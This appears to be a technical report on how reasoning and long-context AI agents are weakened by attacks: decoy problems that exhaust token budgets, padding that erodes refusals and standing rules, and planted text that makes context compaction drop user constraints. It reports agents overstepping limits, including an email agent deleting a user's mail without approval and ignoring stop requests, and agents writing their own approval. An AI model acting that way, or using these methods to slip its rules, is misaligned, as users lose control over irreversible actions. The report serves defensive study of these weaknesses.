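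Asking the models to answer without thinking was much less effective. It worked 56.2% of the time on the model Marco-o1 but never stopped the R1 models or QwQ from reasoning. An attacker who can only plant an email or web page would therefore need a victim who had already installed the tampered model. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of the attack that needs no tampering, only a chosen suffix at the end of the user's prompt. Since the model writes no reasoning, a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning has nothing to check.

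*Process or Result?* (2025) found that sending DeepSeek-R1 its own earlier reasoning about a question could make it stop and return an empty reply. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) then got the same result with simple arithmetic tasks.

The cause of the empty replies is unclear. One explanation was that the model ended its reasoning too early and used up its output on a summary, but *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) presents experiments against it. An empty reply can lead to a bad decision if the harness handles it wrongly, for example by treating an empty reply from a safety check as a finding of no problems.

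### When a decoy uses up the token limit

A decoy problem can cut reasoning short without any instruction to think less. Suppose a model uses an average of 1,300 reasoning tokens on a murder mystery, and a decoy adds 6,400. If the model solves the decoy first, it can use only the tokens remaining under its limit to reason about the mystery.

| Token limit | Left after the decoy | Likely result for an average run |
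|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,600 | Finishes comfortably |
| 8,000 | 1,600 | Finishes with 300 tokens to spare |
| 7,000 | 600 | Stops less than halfway through the mystery |
| 5,000 | 0 | Never reaches the mystery |

All four limits are generous for a normal run. The run lengths are averages, so the 8,000-token limit would still stop many of the longer attacked runs. A model that solves the mystery first will have its answer before it reaches any of these limits, but the user may still receive nothing if a limit stops the model before it writes a reply.

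As a rough estimate based on the science questions, a decoy that used 6,000 of R1-32B's 8,000 tokens and had no other effect might lower accuracy from 54.8% to 41.4%. Lowering the model's reasoning effort wouldn't reliably prevent this, because Kumar and colleagues found that decoys greatly increased reasoning at every effort setting they tried.

### What to do with an unfinished answer

When a run reaches its limit, the harness can return an empty reply, force an answer, retry or hand the task to a person. To compare these options, suppose that the limit stops 40% of attacked runs, that 80% of the runs that finish give the right answer, and that forced answers from stopped runs are right 40% of the time.

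| Response to a stopped run | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an empty reply | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| Force an answer | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Retry once, then return an empty reply | 67% | 17% | 16% |
| Hand over to a person | 48% | 12% | 40%, until the person decides |

Forcing an answer instead of accepting an empty reply produces more right answers, but three times as many wrong ones. If a forced answer is right with probability *c*, it is worth having only when *c* × (the value of a right answer) exceeds (1 − *c*) × (the harm of a wrong one). If *c* is 40%, the value of a right answer must be more than 1.5 times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true when the assistant suggests which newsletters to read, but it probably isn't when the assistant deletes them.

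The retry looks best in this table on the assumption that the second run has a fresh chance of finishing. A decoy that reliably uses up the limit will stop the second run too, and somebody pays for both runs. Leaving out the suspicious page could help, unless it also contains facts the agent needs. Handing the task to a person can avoid a forced guess, but an attacker who triggers enough handovers can overwhelm that person.

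Forced answers also have practical problems. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped open models at different points while they worked on maths and coding problems. Models stopped later usually answered more accurately. When stopped early on hard problems, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long as usual. Requiring an immediate answer in a fixed format shortened the maths responses but made them less accurate.

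In *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) confirmed across four models and five benchmarks that a model can keep reasoning in its answer after the reasoning section closes. Increasing the models' attention to the marker that ends reasoning reduced the problem. An operator whose harness limits only reasoning tokens can therefore still get a much larger bill than expected.

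A gentler approach is to tell the model to hurry. Wu and colleagues found that this did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones the model sometimes abandoned its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which they call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%. The researchers inserted the message into the model's own reasoning. An attacker who controls only a web page can't do that, but their decoy could use up enough of the budget for the harness to send a similar warning.

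### Falling back to less effort or a cheaper model

A service that is running out of budget can also lower the model's reasoning effort or switch to a cheaper model. The GPT-6 Luna results are the closest evidence of how this might affect judgment, but the researchers chose the effort settings themselves and no budget ran low.

They also tested Luna Decisions, which uses the same base model but returns a choice without writing any reasoning. It took about 0.16 seconds per decision and was right 29.2% of the time on poisoned pages, while GPT-6 Luna at low effort took 1.84 seconds and was right 83.3% of the time. The missing reasoning probably explains only part of the accuracy gap, because the products also differ in other ways and GPT-6 Luna still got 54.2% right with reasoning turned off.

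A larger test covered 1,440 tasks and four fast decision models, including Luna Decisions. The models averaged 91.0% accuracy on clean pages, but on 81.2% of tasks, at least one of two false comments made them choose the attacker's answer.

Confidence scores are a poor guide under attack, so a service that sends only uncertain decisions back to a stronger model may miss these errors. When one of the models, Jev 1.13, reported at least 95% confidence, it was wrong in only 0.2% of clean cases but in 96% of cases where the page stated a false result.

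At lower reasoning effort, an agent may also rely more on its own reasoning instead of checking its surroundings. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored agents on this tendency, and o1's scores were 35% higher at low effort than at high effort.

An attacker could combine these weaknesses by using a decoy to drain the budget and then planting a false claim for the weaker model to read. There is evidence for each step, but none of these studies tests them together. A service that switches to a weaker model could limit the damage by also removing the agent's riskier tools. For example, the inbox assistant could keep sorting newsletters but not delete them until its normal budget was restored.

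## How long inputs weaken reasoning and rule-following

An agent can make bad decisions when it has too much to read, even if it has plenty of reasoning tokens left. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, but they may make poor use of text that came hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. The earliest text in an agent's history usually includes the user's request and the standing rules.

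### Why a model may use a long input poorly

One possible cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens it has read. If the relevant passage has a score of *s* and every other token *j* has a score of *s*ⱼ, the passage's share is

exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)).

Suppose exp(*s*) is 1,000 and each unrelated token adds 0.01 to the sum. With 30,000 unrelated tokens, the passage still gets 77% of the attention. If the input instead contained two near-copies of the passage that add 900 each, the passage's share would fall to 36%, even if the copies were only a sentence long. By this formula, misleading near-matches do far more harm than extra length.

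*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured this share in five small open models that had to find a fact in a longer text. The share explained 35–58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while input length explained only 2–8%. Liu didn't alter the share to see whether accuracy changed, so the result is a correlation.

The position of a passage can also affect how well a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, found that models had more trouble with facts in the middle of a long input than with facts at its beginning or end. However, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared 11 positions and found no notable difference on its task.

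Very long inputs may also be rare in a model's training data. A model trained mostly on short texts has had little practice connecting an instruction to an action 100,000 tokens later. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies in this section tested it by training the same model on inputs of different lengths.

### Earlier tests with hidden facts

Researchers often test how models handle long inputs by hiding one sentence in a large amount of unrelated text and asking about it. Most models do well when the question and the sentence share words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, avoids that overlap. For example, the question might be who has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that someone lives beside a particular museum there. Accuracy on these questions fell much faster as the text got longer, although many of them also required outside knowledge.

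Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. It kept each question and the sentence hidden in the input the same, and added only unrelated text. Accuracy fell as the input grew, especially when the question and the sentence had little in common. Chroma called this decline "context rot".

Adding a single near-match, a sentence that resembles the answer but doesn't answer the question, lowered accuracy. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a near-match might give advice from a college professor. Four near-matches lowered accuracy further, and the harm grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one with confidence. For an agent that is about to act, a confident wrong answer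 is much more dangerous than no answer.

### Separating length from retrieval and distraction

These tests don't show whether a model fails because it can't find the relevant text or because it can't reason well when the input is so long. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*.

Researchers split short problems that models could already solve into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. The problems came from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). A fourth task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

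In separate runs, the researchers asked the model to copy the evidence and question word for word, counting a single wrong character as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems correctly both with and without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2 points with the essays added.

Next, they replaced the essays with blank space, which has no content to distract the model. They also tried masking, which hides the extra tokens from the model's attention but leaves the evidence and question just as far apart. Finally, they put the blank space first, so the evidence came right before the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 extra tokens.

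| Task | Accuracy without extra tokens | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked tokens between | Blank space first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| School maths | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| General knowledge | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Programming | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

Some loss remained in every version, which is why Du and colleagues blame length itself. But a model that can recite the evidence on request might still overlook part of it when not asked to recite it. Llama's copying score on the variable task also fell from 100% to 83%, so retrieval failures may explain some of the model's 85-point drop on that task.

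The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models. Both figures match results from the two small open models. Mistral-7B lost 13.9 points on general knowledge with 7,500 tokens of essays, and Llama lost 85 points on the variable task with 30,000. The range leaves out smaller losses, such as Llama's 5.4 points on school maths with 7,500 tokens.

Du and colleagues tested the three commercial models only with blank space, and these models mostly lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable task, 1.0 point on general knowledge, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on school maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths and lost less than 4 on each of the other tasks.

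Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, dropping 67.6 points on general knowledge to 14.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it may have stopped giving answers in the required format. Its results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying mistake in the table.

### Copying out the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant passages from the long input. It then receives a second prompt containing only those passages and the question, so it can reason without the long input in its context.

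Adding 26,250 tokens of essays to school maths problems normally cut Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 35.5%. With recitation, it fell only from 76.2% to 66.7%. Recitation added 5.6 points even without the essays, so not all of its benefit comes from shortening the prompt. GPT-4o gained much less, at most 4 points on two sets of questions about long collections of documents.

The remedy fails if the model copies the wrong passages. This is a particular problem for an agent under attack, because the attacker's text may look relevant. For example, the inbox assistant could copy a newsletter's false claim that the user has approved a deletion, and the claim would then stand out more in the short prompt.

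### Whether length itself is to blame

Liu repeated the masking test and got similar losses on MMLU, but found a problem with the method. In a simpler task, a small model had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens. It was right almost every time when the filler was visible, neutral text, but accuracy fell by 46 points when the same filler was masked. The errors may occur because masking leaves a large gap in the model's numbering of positions, which it would never have seen in training.

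Blank space isn't neutral either. On MMLU, a small Qwen model scored as follows with about 4,000 extra tokens:

| Extra tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The two conditions that Du and colleagues used to remove distraction therefore do more damage here than ordinary text does. But Liu didn't test visible text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, and Llama lost 24.2 points with 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays. Length may well weaken reasoning, at least in small models, even if it barely affects finding a single fact.

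Liu's alternative explanation is that similar statements compete. When the filler included other codes in the same format, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. In a 2,000-token input, one such statement cut the probability of the right code to roughly a quarter of its value in a short input, and six or more cut it to about 3%.

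However, the model has no way to know from the task which of two rival codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The result is strong evidence that contradictions cause errors but weak evidence about the effect of long inputs. Statements about other items, which a careful reader could rule out, did little harm in inputs of up to 2,000 tokens. Chroma's near-matches are a fairer test, because the question contains enough detail for the model to reject them.

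### How newer models score

Models from 2026 handle long inputs much better than earlier models, but most still get worse as the input grows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models in May on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, the models' combined score for inputs of up to 1 million tokens was 24.3% lower than their score for inputs of up to 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

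The losses depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding the right item among similar ones fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but it still scored 98.0 at learning from examples in the input. Some models' context windows were too small for the longest inputs, so the test cut out the middle of those inputs. Part of the average loss therefore comes from models not receiving the full text.

In June 2026, Anthropic published results on GraphWalks, which fills the input with a network of linked points. In one task, the model lists every point a certain number of steps from a starting point. In the other, it lists every point that links directly to a given point.

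| Model | Steps, 256K tokens | Steps, 1M tokens | Direct links, 256K tokens | Direct links, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

The GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, and Anthropic adjusted the prompt and scoring for its own models, so comparisons between the two companies' models are rough. Chroma also points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which makes the problem harder. The drop in scores from 256,000 to 1 million tokens therefore can't all be due to length.

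Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only one long-context test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The model passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, and some runs filled the whole million-token window. The score isn't broken down by context length, so it doesn't show whether the agent got worse as its context filled up.

Long inputs can also make models invent facts more often. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy when inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, although one model lost nothing. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time with the shorter input and 12.4% with the longer one.

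### Refusals in long-context agents

An agent that answers questions well may still behave badly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour with AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and harmful tasks, such as spreading disinformation. It also includes harmless versions of the tasks. They padded the prompts of four models from 2025 with up to 200,000 tokens, and measured how often each agent refused and how much of the task it completed.

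With random tokens as padding, the models changed in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and much less with 200,000 tokens. The abstract gives the final rate as about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the original. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero.
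- DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks.
- GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks at every length tested.

The Grok agent seems to lose its safety training, which sounds like the most alarming result, but its performance on harmful tasks also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An agent that no longer refuses harmful tasks is less dangerous if it can't complete them. Less padding might weaken refusals while leaving the agent capable, but the study doesn't clearly show this.

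GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals don't necessarily make it safer either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of them. Agents also sometimes made several tool calls before refusing, and this became more common with long inputs, especially for Grok. If one of those calls sends data or changes a file, the refusal comes too late to prevent it.

The content and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the padding was fiction, followed by related encyclopedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Padding reduced the performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok more when it came after the task description than before it. An agent usually reads its user's request first and strangers' web pages afterwards, so an attacker's text is usually in the more harmful position.

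### Rules about what not to do

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep following standing rules over a long session. Twelve models worked through a scripted investigation of a software fault. At turn 2, they read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. A final message, sent at some point between turns 5 and 25, asked for a detailed report, and an automatic check then looked for broken rules.

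Mistral Large 3 always included the incident number, but the share of its reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, with no attack or added padding. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed this decline.

Gamage also modelled an attacker who adds 20 tools to the agent's list. The attacker gives no malicious instructions, but the tools' descriptions add about 10,000 tokens to the input. The table shows how often four models obeyed the rule against bullet points, with most figures based on 30 runs.

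| Model | Extra tools | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Yes | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Nemotron 120B | No | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B | Yes | 43% | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 100% | 97% | 97% |

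The extra tools had a large effect on three of the models early in the session. By turn 25, Mistral and Qwen were breaking the rule so often even without the attack that it added almost nothing. Across all 12 models, the extra tools raised the average share of runs with a broken rule from 38% to 51% at turn 5, but only from 47% to 50% at turn 16 and from 52% to 58% at turn 25.

These results only partly support the claim that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Without the extra tools, Mistral also became much more likely to use forbidden code blocks, but it still avoided the word "however" in every report at turn 25. Qwen often broke the requirement to end its reports with a specific tag, doing so in only 23–47% of runs. All eight rules were about formatting, and a model might follow a ban on revealing passwords more reliably than a ban on bullet points.

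Repetition may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of rule. When a model includes the incident number, the number stays in its history as an example for the next reply. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, and a single lapse can lead to more. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of fading attention to the policy file.

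A matched control, run only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, replaced the cloud-computing tools with 20 neutral ones that had slightly longer descriptions. The neutral tools had no effect on Llama. In Gemini, they caused 38% of the increase in broken rules, or about 5 of the 13 points. The content of the tool descriptions therefore mattered more than their length. Nobody has run this control on the models in the table.

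Continued pressure can also make an agent break a rule it followed at first. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that refused an unsafe request later carried it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Some newer models resist much better, but these tests combine persuasion with length, so they don't isolate the effect of length.

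### What an attacker gains from adding text

Gamage tested an attack that added tools, but most of these studies use harmless padding. They expose a weakness that an attacker might use but don't test an attack. The amount of text needed to weaken a model also varies widely. Gamage's attacker added about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), which would fit on a long web page. Small open models lost accuracy with less than that. Grok 4 Fast broke down between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the scores of many of the strongest 2026 models don't drop much until the input reaches several hundred thousand.

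Suppose the inbox assistant has 20,000 tokens of history and an attacker wants to raise that to 100,000. The attacker has to add 80,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. If the harness cuts every email to 10,000 tokens, the assistant has to open at least eight of the attacker's emails. The harness may also summarise the history before it gets that long, which can cause a different failure.

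The attacker may also get the wrong result, such as an agent that refuses harmless work or can't finish its task. This is a nuisance, but the user will notice it. To degrade the agent's judgment unnoticed, the attacker needs enough text to weaken a rule but not so much that the agent stops working. That amount differs between models, and an outsider who can't test the agent would have to guess it.

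Attackers usually need fewer resources to add a few misleading sentences than to pad an input with neutral text. One near-match lowered accuracy in Chroma's tests, and in Liu's, a contradictory statement did far more damage than thousands of neutral tokens. An attacker could combine both methods by hiding a false claim in a long document, since near-matches did more harm in longer inputs. A matched control with the same claim in a short document would show whether the length contributed.

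Gamage recommends repeating the rules before a model is likely to forget them, which would be every 10 turns or fewer for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. None of the experiment's three versions includes reminders, so their benefit is untested. The interval for Qwen fits only the runs without extra tools. With extra tools, Qwen was already breaking the bullet-point rule in 90% of runs by turn 5, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

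For agents that read strangers' text, it would be safer to time reminders by tokens added than by turns. The harness should also copy the rules from its own stored version rather than ask the model to recite them, because an attacker may have planted a false version in the history. The inbox assistant's harness could insert "ask before deleting" just before any step where the delete tool is available, which would keep the rule close to the decision no matter how long the emails are.

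## How summarizing a full context drops an agent's rules

In February 2026, an email agent lost its user's instruction to wait for approval before acting. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails in bulk and continued through three messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

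Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness summarises or deletes older history to free context space. Her instruction was in the part that the harness replaced. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026, Fortune).

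This is one person's account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes it more cautiously as an attempt to delete emails. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored Yue's stop messages, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in command consisting of the single word "stop". Her messages may have failed because they all contained other words.

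Nobody attacked Yue. Ordinary email filled the context, but a stranger could fill it on purpose.

### How compaction works

The harness counts the tokens in the history as the agent works and starts compaction when the count passes a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Some developers set it much lower. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports of compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

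The harness then prompts a model to write a summary, usually the same model that is doing the task, though some harnesses use a cheaper one. It replaces the history with the summary and prompts the agent to continue. From then on, the agent has only the information in the summary and what it can look up again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarizing shrank 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average. One model wrote 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 about a 100,000-token one, so the summary of a long session must fit far more material into nearly the same space.

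Harnesses also give the model different instructions about what to keep. A prompt from Anthropic's documentation calls for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and next steps, and doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. If Yue's copy used that prompt, her rule disappeared even though the summary was supposed to include it.

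Goals survive summarizing better than standing rules for several reasons. One is that people and models naturally describe progress in positive terms, as what is done and what remains, as Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary*. A summary can leave out a prohibition and still make sense. For example, an inbox assistant's summary might record that the assistant has reviewed 300 messages, found 120 newsletters and has 160 messages to go. This describes the job well but gives the agent no reason to wait for permission.

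An agent can also recover its goal from its own work. Salle and colleagues note that an agent can tell what it is building from a half-written program on disk, but not that the user banned internet access.

Whether a summary keeps a rule also depends on where the rule appears. Users often state their rules at the start, while the request for a summary comes at the end. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept 80% of rules from the last user message but only 36% of rules from the first. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the share kept from the first message to 59% and barely changed the share kept from the last.

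### Repeating the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, and 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. A scripted user asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. The user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion. No safeguard outside the model blocked the delete tool.

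In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The sessions came from only 20 original runs, each continued with five different phrases, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide. Still, the 30 sessions must come from at least six of those runs, and none had deletions before compaction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

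The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the rule (37%). In one of the 28, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotions and spam.

In a matched control, the researchers kept the same summaries but repeated the rule in the user's first message after compaction. Unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so the missing rule accounts for a little over half of the failures. In the other 13, the agent had the rule and broke it anyway. For example, it wrote its own statement of approval, or asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A summary that describes the task wrongly may still mislead an agent that has the rule.

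Wang and colleagues then measured how often summaries keep rules in general. They wrote 15 rules, such as showing the user a draft before sending any email, and put one at a time in the first message of a long history. The table shows how many the summaries kept.

| Method | Tool-using agent | Research agent | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
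| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

In the study, compaction retained 17% of rules on average across eight methods. Two of those methods don't ask a language model for a summary and keep almost nothing. Without them, the average rises to about 23%. The range is more informative than either average, since the same model and prompt kept 98% of rules in one setting and 6.7% in another. The chat histories are an extreme case, because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations.

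In a test of 126 rules that people had written in real software requests, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. When a model had to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it, it still chose correctly 80–86% of the time after compaction. Repeating the rule raised this to 93–98%. Many sensible rules are easy to follow by accident, so dropping one often does no harm.

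### Testing whether the missing rule is the cause

Chen built a benchmark in which an agent has to take a specific action to break a rule. Each session starts with the rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does some routine work and is then asked to do something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions.

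| Condition | Sessions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule given, then compaction | 30% |
| Compaction with bulk text from an attacker | 26% |
| Compaction with planted text aimed at the summary | 28% |
| Compaction with the rule protected | 0% |
| The same protection, under attack | 0% |

Compaction undid much of the benefit of having a rule. The effect ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of company policies rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose from 0% to 6%. Models often refuse requests that would break general safety rules even when they haven't been given the rule, so a safety test that covers only such requests would miss most of the problem.

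To find the cause, Chen first compared summaries with and without the rule. On five of the models, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. This comparison could be misleading if summaries tend to drop the rules that are hardest to follow, so Chen then edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when its summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

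GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it had the full history, so length didn't cause the violations in this test. But that history was only about 5,900 tokens long, and in much longer sessions agents can break rules that are still in their context.

Ying and colleagues independently got the same result with five models, only one of which Chen had also tested. Their agents did jobs such as fixing a faulty software release, where the rule was to prepare the fix and wait for approval before applying it. No agent broke its rules in 100 runs with the full history, and none did with a summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, agents broke them in 87% of runs. The researchers chose four tasks that had already produced many violations, and across a wider set of ten the figure was 62%. They also removed the rules from the summaries on purpose, so these figures show what happens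 after a rule is lost, but not how often summarizing loses one.

In a separate experiment on six tasks, Ying and colleagues found no violations when the agent had no forbidden action available, whether or not it knew the rules. When a forbidden action was available, agents broke the rules in 55% of runs if they didn't know them and 9% if they did.

The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the one that acts on it. Chen had three models act on their own and each other's summaries, with 15 sessions for each pairing. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 47% with its own summaries and 7% with GLM-5.1's. A company that tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper model for summaries may need to test the agent again.

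Both the summariser and the agent contribute to the failures in Chen's data, although Chen attributes them only to the summariser. When all three models used DeepSeek's summaries, their violation rates ranged from 33% to 93%.

Harness settings also affect whether the rule survives. Cutting the summary's length limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction made the loss worse, and the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. A method that kept the oldest message along with recent ones had no violations, because the oldest message contained the rule.

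### What an attacker could gain

An outsider can supply much of the text that the summary covers, but can't edit the summary itself. The simplest attack is to add a lot of harmless-looking text. In Chen's benchmark, this led to violations in 26% of sessions, slightly fewer than the 30% with ordinary compaction.

The attack had no advantage here because the benchmark compacts every session anyway. A deployed harness compacts only when the history gets long, so an attacker would gain by forcing a compaction that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose the inbox assistant has 40,000 tokens of history, a threshold of 100,000 and only a few emails left to sort. It would normally finish with its rules intact, but emails containing another 60,000 tokens would trigger compaction first. If Chen's results carried over, the risk of a violation would rise from 0% to about 30%, but the benchmark doesn't test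 this.

An attacker has less to gain from an agent that already compacts its context several times per session, although extra rounds of compaction could still remove rules that survived the first.

The attacker also needs the agent to attempt something the rule forbids. Chen assumes an attacker who controls only the material the agent reads, but in the paper the attacker also makes the forbidden request. A real outsider would have to wait for the user to ask, or plant the request in an email, which is ordinary prompt injection. Inbox cleaning is more exposed than most tasks because it can lead the agent to delete emails without any further request.

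Chen's second attack plants text meant to influence what the summary leaves out. One fixed wording raised GLM-5.1's violation rate from 0% to 22% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 19% to 0%. Chen then tried several wordings, including one written to look like a message about the token budget, and kept the most effective one for each model. On the five company policies, violation rates reached 65% for Claude, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek.

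The paper describes Claude's result as a rise from 0% to 65%, but the 0% comes from the weaker wording. A bulky document without the planted instruction already produced 40%, so the instruction added 25 points. Choosing the best of several wordings probably inflates even that increase. This part of the attack also works by getting the summariser to follow an outsider's instruction, so it isn't evidence of harm from exhaustion.

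### Why task scores don't reveal the loss

Although compaction loses so much, doing it more often barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long jobs such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Salle and colleagues tested both models, which have context windows of about a million tokens, with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest.

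GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did perform worse on research papers at a lower threshold, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. The study used only a few tasks and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small losses in the newer models.

The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its version on the original. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The average number of rules missing per summary was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

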